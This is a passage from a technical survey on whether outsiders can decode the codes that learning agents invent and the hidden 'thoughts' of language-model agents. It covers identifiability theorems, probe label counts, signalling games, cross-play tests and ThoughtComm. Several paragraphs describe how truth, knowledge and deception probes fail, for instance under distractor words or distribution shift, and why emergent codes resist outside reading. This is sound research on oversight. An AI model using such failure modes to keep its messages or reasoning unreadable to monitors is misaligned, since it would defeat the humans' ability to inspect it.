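which is 4.3 for four symbols and about 88,000 for 10,000 symbols. Structure reduces the number. When a comparison of trays has revealed which symbols are opposites, two labelled symbols that are not opposites determine the four-symbol code.

To determine an affine map (multiplication by a matrix, then a constant shift) in $d$ dimensions, the outsider needs $d+1$ examples labelled with all $d$ true values. The map has $d^2 + d$ unknown numbers, and each example gives $d$ equations. The examples must be in general position, meaning that no flat subspace of lower dimension contains them all. For activations with 4,096 numbers, the outsider needs 4,097 noise-free examples. Reading just one property takes as many, because a linear probe with a constant term has 4,097 coefficients.

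Two examples are too few for colour and size. Suppose the message is $(c+s,\; c-s)$, and one labelled object has $c = s = 0$ and another has $c = s = 1$. A decoder that swaps colour and size fits both labels, because the two values are equal in each object. A third labelled object with $c = 1$ and $s = 0$ rules out the swap.

More labels are needed when the labels are noisy. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, a least-squares probe fitted to $N$ examples has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2(d+1)/N$, averaged over those examples. Reducing this error to 1% of the noise variance takes about 410,000 labels when $d = 4{,}096$.

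No finite number of labels determines an arbitrary smooth rescaling of a variable. Suppose the outsider has a label for every whole centimetre. The function

$$g(s) = s + 0.15\sin(2\pi s)$$

is smooth, always rises, and equals $s$ at every whole number. But it turns 2.25 cm into 2.40 cm. The labels still provide bounds, because an object that falls between the 2 cm and 3 cm anchors must have a size between those values. A limit on curvature makes the bounds tighter. If the second derivative of the rescaling is at most $M$ and the anchors are $h$ apart, joining them with straight lines gives an error of at most $Mh^2/8$.

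If any smooth invertible map of colour and size together is possible, even these bounds disappear. Such a map can be correct on every labelled object and still move a chosen unlabelled object to almost any other combination of colour and size.

Assumptions can replace some anchors. If the outsider knows the distribution of sizes and one label shows which end of the scale is large, an object's rank determines its size. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that fixing the latent distributions in enough contexts can remove every ambiguity from an iVAE, including order and scale. The answer is then unique, but it will be wrong if the analyst fixed the wrong distributions.

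Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, analysed how many noisy labels it takes to name variables that a learner has already recovered up to order and separate transformations. For each named concept, their method fits a regression on all the learned variables, with a penalty that favours using only one of them. It then chooses the best one-to-one matching between variables and names. If each transformation is a weighted sum of $p$ known functions, a sufficient number of labelled examples is

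$$N \ge \frac{64\,c^2\sigma^2\left(p + \sqrt{8p\log(d/\delta)} + 8\log(d/\delta)\right)}{E^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of variables, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the label noise, $E$ is the permitted error in the regression weights, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. The constant $c$ grows with the correlation between variables, which must be below 1/14. Suppose $\sigma = 0.1$, $p = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$, the true weights are 1 and correlations are at most 1/28. The formula then gives about 2,500 examples for matching ten variables and only about 4,500 for matching 1,000. For transformations of unknown form, Fokkema and colleagues prove only that the matching becomes correct as the number of labels grows without limit.

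Their experiments often needed fewer labels. On simulated data with ten variables, 20 examples were enough to match the variables from one learner almost perfectly. Variables from an iVAE were harder to match; 20% were mismatched after 100 examples and 2% after 1,000. After 10,000, every match was correct, but the matched variables explained only 28% of the variance in the true ones, so labels can match a variable correctly even when the learner has recovered it badly.

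### When messages lose information

Like the recovery theorems, the argument so far assumes that different states produce different messages. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) gives an example where this assumption fails, a picture of a tree and a robot with a ball hidden behind one of them. No analysis of the picture can determine which one hides the ball.

A sender that has only four symbols for all colours and sizes loses information in the same way. Its rule divides the objects into four groups, and any decoder gives the same answer for every object in a group. If the outsider has objects paired with messages, they can recover at most which objects are in the same group. From messages alone, the outsider learns only how common each group is.

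The members of a group may have nothing in common. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, compared two standard training games. In the reconstruction game, the receiver tries to reproduce the object, and the loss is the squared distance between its output and the original. The best output for a message is the average of its group, so the best sender makes the objects within each group as similar as possible. In the discrimination game, the receiver picks the object out of a set of candidates. With two candidates drawn independently, the best sender minimises

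$$\sum_m P(m)^2,$$

where $P(m)$ is the frequency of message $m$. This depends only on the sizes of the groups, so any division into equally common groups is optimal, even a random one.

Suppose a sender has two symbols for the four kinds of object in the sorting game. It could use one symbol for red and the other for blue, or one for "red and small or blue and large" and the other for the remaining two kinds. Both codes have $\sum_m P(m)^2 = 1/2$, so they do equally well at discrimination. If we write each property as 0 or 1, the reconstruction loss is 0.25 for the colour code and 0.5 for the second code, which is no better than sending no message. A decoder that expected each symbol to stand for one property would fail on the second code.

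Trained agents fell between these extremes. On images of simple shapes, Ben Zion and colleagues measured how much the inputs behind each message varied, and compared this with a random assignment that had the same group sizes. Reconstruction training reduced the variation by 48%, and discrimination training by 18%. But the discrimination agents picked the right image out of 41 more often, 62% of the time against 32%. Success at a task is therefore a poor guide to whether the agents' messages have describable meanings.

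Noise adds another ambiguity, which Squires and Ravikumar illustrate with an example. In terms of the sorting game, suppose half the messages are k and half are l. It could be that half the objects are red, and the sender always writes k for red and l for blue. It could also be that three quarters of the objects are red, and the sender writes k for two thirds of the red objects and l for everything else. The message frequencies are the same in both cases, but an object labeled l is certain to be blue in the first case and has a one-half probability of being blue in the second.

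Sequences can restore some of the information that a single observation loses. If earlier frames of a video show the ball rolling towards the tree, the viewer can infer where it is hidden. *CaRiNG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies the identifiability of latent causes in such sequential data, where the map from causes to observations is not invertible. An outsider who reads a whole conversation may therefore recover more than one who reads its messages separately.

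### Why probes work, and where they stop

Probes often read properties from activations accurately, which is consistent with the limit because probes learn from labelled activations. Two accounts that predict the same activations but different labels are no longer observationally equivalent once the labels are available, so the labels can rule one of them out.

Without labels, the limit returns. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method by Burns and colleagues, looks for a language model's knowledge by comparing its activations for a question followed by "yes" with those for the same question followed by "no". It trains a probe whose outputs $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the two versions minimise

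$$\big(p^+ + p^- - 1\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second pushes the probe to be confident. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that minimizing both terms doesn't single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no feature $h$ of the questions, setting $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ makes both terms zero.

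They also tested this on activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, as it processed film reviews. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, CCS and two other unsupervised methods fell to chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The other two methods detected the added word instead, as did CCS from many of its random starting points. The activations still contained the sentiment, but it was less prominent. Even when CCS finds the right feature, it can't determine which of its two groups means "true", and Farquhar and colleagues note that the evaluation of CCS uses labelled answers to settle this.

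A labelled probe escapes the limit only for inputs like those in its training data. Suppose colour equals size in every labelled object. The second entry of the message $(c+s,\; c-s)$ is then always zero. Writing the entries as $x_1$ and $x_2$, the probe

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + \alpha x_2)$$

fits the colour labels perfectly for every $\alpha$. It reads colour if $\alpha = 1$ and size if $\alpha = -1$. On a new object with $c = 1$ and $s = 0$, the first version gives 1 and the second gives 0. High accuracy on more objects from the same tray would not reveal the difference.

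Probes of language models fail in similar ways. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that probes trained to detect true statements failed on negated ones, which suggests they had learned something merely correlated with truth. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for language proficiency lost 37.9% of their performance on data outside the training distribution, apparently because they relied on language and topic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long texts and multi-turn conversations.

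When a probe fails to transfer, the model's activations may still contain the information it was meant to detect. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on three other data sets. Restricting a probe to a few well-chosen principal components of the training activations made it perform almost as well as probes trained on the test data. The original labels fit both the transferable directions and surface features of the training set. When a language model chose the components based on the examples that activated them most and least, the probe closed 78% of the gap to the best-case result on one data set, but only 25% on another.

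An outsider who controls the sender's inputs can break such correlations, but only for properties that they think to vary and can vary separately.

Some properties are hard to label. Farquhar and colleagues point out that researchers lack a ground truth for what a language model knows, as opposed to what the researchers themselves think they know. They can label a statement as true, but if the model believes every true statement in the training set, a probe for truth and a probe for belief fit the labels equally well.

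An outsider can sometimes detect that the labels are missing a property. If two objects with the same labelled colour and size consistently get different messages, the sender is responding to another property, perhaps gloss or weight. Identifying it requires new labels or new inputs.

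## Do agents that learn to communicate settle on the same code?

Relabelling the symbols in the sorting game doesn't change the score, so all 24 one-to-one codes are equally good. To write this as an equation, let $\sigma$ be the sender's rule, which turns bins into symbols, and $\rho$ the receiver's rule, which turns symbols back into bins. For any reshuffling $\pi$ of the symbols,

$$(\rho\circ\pi^{-1})\circ(\pi\circ\sigma) = \rho\circ\sigma.$$

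The reward therefore does not favor any of the 24 codes, so which one the agents learn depends on their random starting weights and on chance early in training.

Game theorists call this a signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the smallest version, which has two states, two messages and two perfect codes.

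Learning can also end in an imperfect code. In the model studied in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011), the sender has an urn for each state and draws a ball to choose a signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal and draws a ball to choose an action. After every success, both add another ball of the kind they drew. In the sorting game, such a pair could end up using k for all red objects, l and m interchangeably for small blue ones, and n for large blue ones. The receiver then has to guess the size of every red object, so the pair succeeds 75% of the time. The paper proved that this learning rule has a positive probability of settling on codes of this kind, so an outsider can't assume that four symbols stand for four bins.

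Even a perfect score doesn't show that two agents interpret symbols in the same way. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), agents took turns as sender and receiver in a game with two states and two actions. The sender couldn't see the receiver's action, and neither agent knew in advance which action suited which state. Across 1,000 runs, pairs learned to earn the maximum reward, but in about 40% of them the sender would never have responded to its own signal with the action the receiver took.

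This can happen because an agent's rule for sending only has to match its partner's rule for receiving, so the two directions can use opposite codes. With three agents who all talk to each other, each agent's signals must work for both of the others. All three must then interpret signals the same way, which rules out opposite codes. In groups of three, senders and receivers agreed in 98% of episodes by the end of training.

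### When the best codes differ only in their labels

In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Mihir Chauhan and Aniket Bera consider agents that cooperate over several steps, where one agent sees something that another needs to know and can send only a limited number of bits per step. They prove that, under certain conditions, any optimal protocol can be turned into any other by relabelling.

The relabelling may vary with the context, meaning information both agents share, such as the step number or earlier messages. Suppose a pair plays the sorting game twice in a row. Both agents know which round it is, so they can assign symbols differently in each, which gives $24^2 = 576$ perfect protocols. These fall into 24 families if we allow only global relabellings, which make the same swap in both rounds, but they all belong to one family if the swap can differ between rounds.

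Some of the theorem's assumptions are technical. The numbers of states, messages and steps must be finite, rewards must be bounded, the channel must be free of noise, and the agents must know the protocol and the environment. The more restrictive assumptions are these:

- The channel is too small to achieve the best result that unlimited communication would allow.
- The tasks are varied enough that merging distinctions the best code makes would cost reward.
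- No two different ways of grouping the sender's observations earn exactly the same reward.

The proof relies on a protocol's reward depending on which observations share a message, but not on which symbol they share. There are finitely many ways to group observations by message, and the last assumption ensures that only one is best. All optimal protocols therefore use this grouping and can differ only in how they label the groups within each context. The conclusion depends largely on that last assumption, which rules out ties.

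Several codes can easily tie for the best score. If the sorting game has only three symbols, two of the four bins must share one. When the bins are equally common, merging any of the six possible pairs gives a score of 75%, so there are six families of optimal codes. Ties can remain when the frequencies are unequal. Suppose 40% of objects are red and small, 30% red and large, 20% blue and small, and 10% blue and large. Merging the rarest bin with any of the other three lowers the score by 10 percentage points, which leaves three optimal families. But if the receiver gets half credit for the right colour, only the family that merges the two blue bins is optimal.

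Chauhan and Bera also enumerated every protocol in a small set of tasks, so they did not have to rely on training to find the best ones.

| Number of symbols | Is the channel too small? | Best possible score | Families of optimal protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 0.950 | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.975 | 2 |
| 4 | No | 1.000 | 1 |

With three symbols, the channel is too small, but two groupings tie for best. A tight channel therefore isn't enough to make the code identifiable up to relabelling. With four symbols, there is only one family even though the channel is large enough, so a tight channel isn't always necessary either. An outsider who knows there is only one family still needs anchors to learn what the symbols stand for in each context.

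### What an optimal message contains

A second theorem in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* shows that when capacity is scarce, an optimal message depends only on what matters for the receiver's choice. This includes the receiver's advantage, which is how much better one action would be than another.

Suppose the sender uses several messages for large red objects, depending on their exact shade, although shade doesn't affect the correct bin. If the sender instead picks one of those messages at random, regardless of shade, the receiver does just as well and the channel carries less information. The original protocol can't have been optimal, because it used capacity to transmit shade.

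Chauhan and Bera checked this result on small tasks where the best possible score was 1.0, of which communication contributed 0.20. A code designed to reconstruct the sender's observation as accurately as possible used the same number of bits but scored 0.9064, losing 47% of the value of communicating. The percentage depends on the tasks, but the theorem shows more generally that using scarce capacity for irrelevant details is a mistake. A decoder designed to reconstruct what the sender saw may therefore target information that an efficient sender left out.

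Learned codes only partly follow this pattern. Chauhan and Bera predicted that messages guiding a vehicle would track the direction it had to steer, not the fixed name of the goal's sector, but the code their agents learned carried both about equally. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes optimal protocols, but it limits what an outsider can infer from the theorem about the protocols that training produces.

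### Pairing strangers

Chauhan and Bera tested whether separately trained agents could understand one another. In their task, a drone sees which of four sectors contains a goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. The vehicle can't sense the goal from more than 0.7 metres away, so it depends on the drone, which sends one of four symbols at each step. The researchers trained 25 pairs from different random seeds, then tested all 600 combinations of a drone from one pair with a vehicle from another, a method called cross-play.

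The success rate was 98.0% with the training partner and 14.4% with a stranger. A scripted vehicle that drove to one sector without any messages succeeded 24.2% of the time, so following a stranger's messages was worse than ignoring them.

If each code had simply named the four sectors, strangers should succeed about 25% of the time, because a random reshuffling of four symbols leaves one in place on average. The lower figure suggests that the codes differ in more than their labels. Even when codes differ only in their labels, strangers may gain nothing from messages on average. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, the partner had three possible states, and messages between training partners raised the accuracy of actions that depended on the partner's state from 0.333 to 0.911. A random reshuffling of three symbols gives the right state one time in three on average, which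 is no better than guessing. Two of the six reshufflings get every state wrong, and one happens to get every state right.

Chauhan and Bera then tried to repair the misunderstandings by relabelling the symbols. The gap between training partners and strangers was 0.836. A global relabelling recovered 0.173 of this gap, and a separate relabelling for each of four contexts recovered 0.147. A shuffled control, which should have destroyed any correspondence between the codes, recovered 0.086, and its confidence interval overlapped those of both relabellings. Even allowing for statistical uncertainty, the best relabelling left at least 77% of the gap.

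A decoder trained to read the goal's sector from the messages also failed to transfer:

| Messages being decoded | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the pair used to train the decoder | 0.535 |
| From another pair, without relabelling | 0.271 |
| From another pair, after relabelling | 0.416 |
| None (always guessing the most common sector) | 0.445 |

The first row shows that a code carries information about the sector, but the decoder beats the guess by only nine percentage points. The vehicle does much better with the same messages because it receives a new one at every step and has its own observations, so no single message has to identify the sector. An outsider who judged the code by this decoder would underestimate its usefulness.

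### Does the failure refute the theorem?

Chauhan and Bera argue that their driving task is a poor test of relabelling by context. Episodes end when the vehicle reaches the goal, so the later contexts rarely occur. The four contexts averaged 1,270.5, 484.5, 8.8 and 1.6 usable steps. They therefore had to estimate the last two relabellings from about nine and two steps, and those relabellings mostly fitted noise. A different division into contexts had the same problem. A proper test would need a task in which all contexts occur often.

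This explains why relabelling by context did slightly worse than global relabelling, but not why both did so badly. The first two contexts contain more than 99% of the steps, so if the codes had differed only by a relabelling within each, there would have been plenty of data to find it, and most of the gap should have closed. Either the agents' codes didn't depend on these contexts, or they grouped the drone's observations differently, which could happen if they mixed sector and steering information in different ways.

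Neither possibility contradicts the theorem, because it applies only to optimal protocols that meet its assumptions. The learned protocols had near-optimal success rates, but that doesn't make them optimal. The channel may also have had too much capacity. A hand-designed code with the same four symbols succeeded 99.9% of the time, and a vehicle with an unrestricted channel succeeded every time, so the four-symbol limit had almost no effect.

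In another task, training often failed to find a useful code. Two robot arms had to move a bar to a target that only one of them could see. A hand-designed sender with four symbols achieved a success rate of 0.936. A learned sender with the same number of symbols achieved 0.562, not significantly better than the 0.494 achieved without messages. When Chauhan and Bera started training from agents that already knew how to act on the hand-designed code, the learned sender reached 0.857. These agents had also inherited trained movements and received twice as much training in total, so the receiver's understanding doesn't explain the whole improvement. But the result shows that four symbols were enough and that a learned code could survive further training, so the main difficulty was finding one.

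### What helps strangers agree

Some kinds of message make agreement much more likely. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) replaced symbols with sketches made of straight strokes. The sender saw an image, such as a handwritten digit, and drew a sketch. The receiver had to choose a different image of the same kind from ten candidates. Kim trained 16 separate groups at each of several group sizes, then tested communication between groups.

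With handwritten digits, the success rate between agents from different groups rose from 0.229 for groups of one to 0.898 for groups of 256. The success rate within a group was 0.95, and guessing would have given 0.1. With small colour photographs, the rate between groups rose from 0.157 for groups of one to 0.460 for groups of 64, compared with 0.60 within a group.

Unlike interchangeable symbols, strokes have positions and shapes that can resemble the object. As groups grew, their sketches became more similar to reference sketches that Kim had optimised only to look like the original images. Agents with sketches closer to these references also communicated better with strangers. Large groups seem to encourage this resemblance because a sketch has to work for many receivers with different habits. Training many senders with a single receiver, or many receivers with a single sender, helped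 much less.

Large groups produce statistical identifiability, since separate training runs reach similar codes. People may still be unable to read these codes, as even the largest groups drew sketches that looked highly abstract. All the agents used the same type of image-processing network, so it is uncertain how well the result would hold between agents with different designs.

Language models share a lot of culture through their training text, but this doesn't guarantee a common code. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), agents could accept a penalty to reveal a fact openly and avoid misunderstanding. They often chose an arbitrary signalling convention instead, and justified it as the only natural one. Most failures occurred because partners assumed different conventions. A second group of agents, which wrote computer code, tended to base conventions on alphabetical order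 but often disagreed about the ordering. A sender's plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence of what a receiver will understand.

### What learned codes carry

A decoder may read a code correctly and still find content that has no effect on the receiver. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguished positive signalling, where messages depend on what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change the receiver's behaviour. They trained agents on simple games with changing payoffs and found that messages predicted the sender's next action. The correlation was just as strong when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before delivery, so it didn't depend on the messages being useful.

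The correlation came from the design of the network, which used the same internal layers to choose actions and messages. When Lowe and colleagues gave each agent separate networks for the two, the correlation almost disappeared. A decoder could have read the original agents' intentions from their messages, but it would have been wrong to conclude from this that the agents were informing each other.

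The meaning of a symbol may also depend on the conversation. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) trained one agent to ask about two properties of a hidden object and another to answer. The 64 objects varied in colour, shape and style. When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols. For example, both (14, 31) and (40, 1) meant a filled red triangle. The agents did well on familiar objects, but their success rate on new combinations of properties was only 25.6%.

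When Kottur and colleagues gave the answering agent 12 symbols, the agents reused symbols for different properties depending on the question, and the second symbol of an answer could be interpreted only together with the first. Symbols acquired consistent meanings only when the researchers limited the answering agent to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Even then, an outsider would need to know the question to interpret the answer, because the same symbol could name a colour in reply to one question and a shape in reply to another.

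The boundaries between symbols also don't have to match the boundaries between properties. The recurring patterns listed in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) include many single symbols that stand for values of two attributes at once, as if one symbol in the sorting game meant "red and large".

Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, measured how often separate properties get separate symbols. Two senders each watched a video of a different ball sliding down a ramp and bouncing. Each described its ball with two symbols from an alphabet of five, and the receiver had to say which ball was bouncier and which had more friction. In 54% of 80 training runs, one symbol mainly encoded bounciness and the other friction. In the rest, both symbols mixed the two properties. The mixed codes were only slightly less accurate on new combinations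 (75.9% against 79.3%), so it would have been hard to tell from accuracy which type of code a pair had learned.

A code with a separate symbol for each property can be relabelled in far fewer ways than an unstructured code. With five levels for each of the two properties, and one symbol per level, there would be $2 \times (5!)^2 = 28{,}800$ ways to label the code, including swapping the two positions. An unstructured code for the same 25 combinations could be labelled in $25!$ ways, or about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$.

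To confirm that a receiver used the separated symbols in this way, Kaszyński froze a trained sender and gave a new receiver a different task, which was to judge whether the first ball's bounciness was greater than the second ball's friction. Erasing either of the two relevant symbols reduced accuracy by about 15 percentage points, while erasing either of the others reduced it by less than three. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows which symbols affected the answer.

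New receivers given messages from another frozen sender scored 81.8% on the original comparison and 89.8% on the comparison between different properties. But a network that saw only one message and had to report the level of a property was right 23% of the time, against 20% by chance. Kaszyński concludes that the messages encode comparisons rather than absolute values.

That conclusion needs care, because each sender saw only one ball, so its message couldn't contain a comparison with the other. The message must have contained information about the sender's own ball, or the receiver couldn't have compared the two. With five equally common levels, even a rough ranking would help to predict the level. The failure may therefore lie partly in how the network learned to read single messages, especially since the test used new combinations of properties. The result still shows that a decoder can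 succeed at one question and fail at a closely related one, even when the messages contain information relevant to both.

Some messages describe a rule instead of an object or a property. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026), the sender has to communicate a rule that the receiver then applies to a new input. Training could end with the sender giving the same message for every rule, but staged experience or a penalty on uninformative messages prevented this. A decoder for such a code has to recover an operation, which a list of objects paired with messages might not reveal.

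Automated tools can speed up the search for meanings, but they need a list of candidates. The method in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* groups messages by a known attribute of the images they describe, such as shape. It then finds positions where every message in a group has the same symbol, and discards those where the symbol is also the same across all groups. This suits codes that use a fixed position for each attribute. It can't identify an attribute the researcher didn't list. It could also miss codes like those of Kottur and colleagues, where a symbol's meaning depends on the question, unless the researcher also groups the messages by question.

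## Can the thoughts of language-model agents be recovered from their hidden states?

Unlike agents trained from scratch, which have to invent a code, language-model agents already share a human language. They can also pass each other hidden states. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied identifiability theory to these states in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*. They assume that a set of latent "thoughts" generates the hidden states of all the agents, and state theorems about which thoughts an outsider can recover and which agents hold them. These theorems build on the approach of the 2022 theorem about structural sparsity, which the lead author also worked on.

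A thought in this sense is any latent variable that affects the hidden states, including the topic of the question or the length of the answer.

### Who holds which thought

The paper's example has two agents that advise on how to get to the airport. Agent 1 considers luggage and speed, and recommends a car. Agent 2 considers speed and punctuality, and recommends a train. Write the three thoughts as $Z = (L, S, P)$, for luggage, speed and punctuality. The model is

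$$H = f(Z),$$

where $H$ joins the hidden states of all the agents into one list and $f$ is an unknown smooth, invertible function.

An agent holds a thought if the thought affects at least one number in its state. The zeros in the Jacobian of $f$ record who holds what. Real states contain thousands of numbers, but suppose that agent 1's state has two and agent 2's has one. With a 1 for every entry that is not always zero, the pattern is

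$$B(J_f) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns stand for luggage, speed and punctuality. Only the speed column has entries in both agents' rows, so speed is the only shared thought.

Now a learner fits its own function $\hat f$ and its own thoughts $\hat Z$. They must reproduce the distribution of $H$, and the Jacobian of $\hat f$ may have no more nonzero entries than the true one. Under some further conditions, the paper states three results for any pair of agents:

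- **Shared thoughts (Theorem 1).** A true shared thought does not depend on any recovered thought that only one of the two agents holds. In the example, $\partial S/\partial \hat L = \partial S/\partial \hat P = 0$.
- **Private thoughts (Theorem 2).** A true thought that only one agent holds does not depend on any recovered thought that the other agent holds, so $\partial L/\partial \hat S = \partial L/\partial \hat P = 0$.
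- **Structure (Theorem 3).** The pattern $B(J_{\hat f})$ equals $B(J_f)$ apart from the order of the columns.

The proofs start from the chain rule. If $h$ is the function that turns $Z$ into $\hat Z$, then

$$J_{\hat f}(\hat Z) = J_f(Z)\, J_h^{-1}(Z).$$

When the true Jacobian varies enough between inputs, a combination of its rows isolates a single thought, such as speed. Any number affected by speed is then also affected, in the learner's model, by every recovered thought that speed depends on. A matching argument shows that the learner's Jacobian has at least as many nonzero entries as the true one. It is not allowed to have more, so the two patterns of nonzero entries agree. Since speed affects both agents, every recovered thought it depends on must also affect both, which excludes luggage and punctuality.

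### What stays mixed

Theorem 1 separates the shared thoughts from the others, but it does not separate the shared thoughts from one another. Suppose both agents also consider cost, $K$, and every number that depends on speed also depends on cost. A learner could then recover $S+K$ and $S-K$ instead of speed and cost themselves. This is consistent with the theorem because neither combination depends on luggage or punctuality.

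More agents can help. For example, if a third agent considers speed but not cost, applying the theorem to agents 1 and 3 shows that speed does not depend on the recovered cost. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining results from different pairs of agents to find out how thoughts are distributed across a large group.

Even in the original example, with a single shared thought, the outsider recovers only some invertible function of speed. The outsider can't tell that the recovered quantity represents speed, or whether higher values mean faster or slower.

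### A gap in the theorem on private thoughts

Theorem 2 does not follow from its assumptions. Let the learner keep speed and punctuality but replace luggage with

$$\hat L = L + S.$$

Agent 1's state is a function $f_1(L, S)$, which the learner can write as $f_1(\hat L - S,\; S)$. The state still depends on only two thoughts, and agent 2's state is unchanged, so the Jacobian has no more nonzero entries than before. The other conditions also hold. But $L = \hat L - \hat S$ depends on the recovered speed $\hat S$, which agent 2 holds, and Theorem 2 rules out this dependence.

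The mistake is to infer that private and shared thoughts cannot depend on each other because they are different variables. That conclusion requires at least statistical independence, which is not one of the model's assumptions. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2023) has a similar result about recovering variables found in only one view, and that result explicitly requires those variables to be independent of the shared ones.

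Independence solves the problem if agent 1 has one private thought, since $L+S$ is not independent of $S$, but it isn't enough if agent 1 has two. Suppose luggage and comfort are independent standard Gaussians, and the learner rotates the pair by an angle that depends on speed. The rotated pair has the same distribution at every speed, so it is independent of speed. But nobody can work out luggage from it without knowing the speed.

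The gap would also close if a number in agent 1's state depended on luggage alone, because replacing $L$ with $L+S$ would then add a nonzero entry. Structural sparsity requires this kind of pattern.

*Diverse Dictionary Learning*, a 2026 paper with the same lead author, repeats the faulty step, so its guarantee is weaker than its theorem suggests. If one part of a message is about colour and size and another is about size, weight and gloss, the recovered size variable is unmixed, but the supposed colour variable may also contain size.

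### When the sparsest account is wrong

A learner that seeks the sparsest solution can also miss the shared thoughts. In the airport example, it could treat the three numbers in the agents' states as the thoughts themselves. Then $\hat f$ copies its input, and its Jacobian has three nonzero entries, while the true Jacobian has six. This solution fits the data perfectly, but the two agents share no thoughts in it.

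The theorems exclude this account only through a technical condition. It requires that, at the points used in the proof, multiplying the true Jacobian by a constant matrix $M$ with nonzero entries in the same places as $J_h^{-1}$ gives zero wherever the learner's Jacobian is zero. The real $J_h^{-1}$ can vary from point to point so that effects cancel everywhere, but a constant matrix generally can't. The condition therefore excludes accounts whose zeros depend on such cancellation.

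In this example, the condition excludes exactly the account that a sparsity-seeking learner would select, though Zheng and colleagues call it mild. An outsider also can't check the condition without knowing $f$. The 2022 theorem had a more natural defence because it assumed independent latent variables. Agent 1's numbers and agent 2's number all depend on speed, so they would generally fail an independence test. But independence is hard to justify for the reasons behind a decision. An agent trying not to miss a flight, for example, is likely to give weight to both speed and punctuality.

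A count of nonzero entries has no useful gradient for training, so the system built on the theorems instead penalises the sum of the entries' absolute values (an L1 penalty). This sum depends on the scale of the latent variables. If the learner multiplies every thought by 10 and adjusts $\hat f$ to compensate, every derivative shrinks to a tenth and the penalty falls by 90%, but no more entries become zero. The published loss doesn't prevent this, although the starting weights and limited training time may do so in practice. Trained networks also rarely produce exact zeros, so someone has to choose a cut-off below which entries count as zero before deciding which agents hold which thoughts.

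Invertibility is a strong assumption for these states. The system uses only the state at the last token each agent generated. If an agent considered luggage early in its answer but the last token's state no longer reflects luggage, no method can recover it from $H$. *Beyond tokens* notes that hidden states contain less information than a model's full key-value (KV) cache, the stored vectors that let the model attend to earlier tokens.

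The proofs also assume that the learner uses the true number of thoughts. Nobody knows this number for a real agent, or whether there is a natural one.

### Simulations where the answer is known

Zheng and colleagues tested their approach on artificial data, which they made by applying random invertible functions to variables drawn from Laplace distributions. The simplest test had two observed variables and three latent parts, one shared and two private. They used $R^2$, the share of variance explained, to measure how well each recovered part matched the true one. An autoencoder with a sparsity penalty recovered all three parts, while the same kind of network without the penalty did not separate them.

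A high $R^2$ for the matching part does not rule out contamination from another part. For example, the recovered $L+S$ would still predict luggage fairly well. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* tested for contamination by measuring how well recovered parts predicted parts they should be unrelated to. In simulations with three to five dimensions, these scores were much lower than those for variables known to be mixed. But the simulations used a VAE, whose pressure towards independence could have prevented contamination that the theorem does not rule out.

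In a larger test, Zheng and colleagues used eight settings with up to 1,024 latent variables and an equal number of observed ones. The average correlation between recovered and true variables exceeded the level researchers usually accept as evidence of identifiability. This shows that the method can work at scale on synthetic data, but not that the hidden states of language models resemble those data.

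### From recovered thoughts to better answers

The working system, ThoughtComm, passes the agents' joined states through the autoencoder and gives each agent only the recovered thoughts that affect that agent's state, weighted by how many agents hold them. A small network called an adapter turns these thoughts into a prefix, one or more vectors placed before the agent's next input. The agents still see one another's text messages.

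In the main experiments, three agents debated mathematics problems for two rounds. Zheng and colleagues trained the autoencoder and adapter on 500 problems and evaluated the system on another 500, using five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They mainly compared the system with multi-agent finetuning, which trains the language models themselves for different roles in the debate. The table shows accuracy for two of the models.

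| Model and benchmark | Single answer | Multi-agent finetuning | ThoughtComm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 43.6% | 75.8% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 67.4% | 84.2% | 85.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 36.2% | 39.7% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 60.8% | 69.2% | 68.4% |

ThoughtComm did better than finetuning in nine of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, where the 0.8-point difference is well within the reported error of about two points for each figure. Zijian Li, a co-author of the paper, said in *Mind meld* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, where Li works, that the method did less well than ordinary language on creative and open-ended problems.

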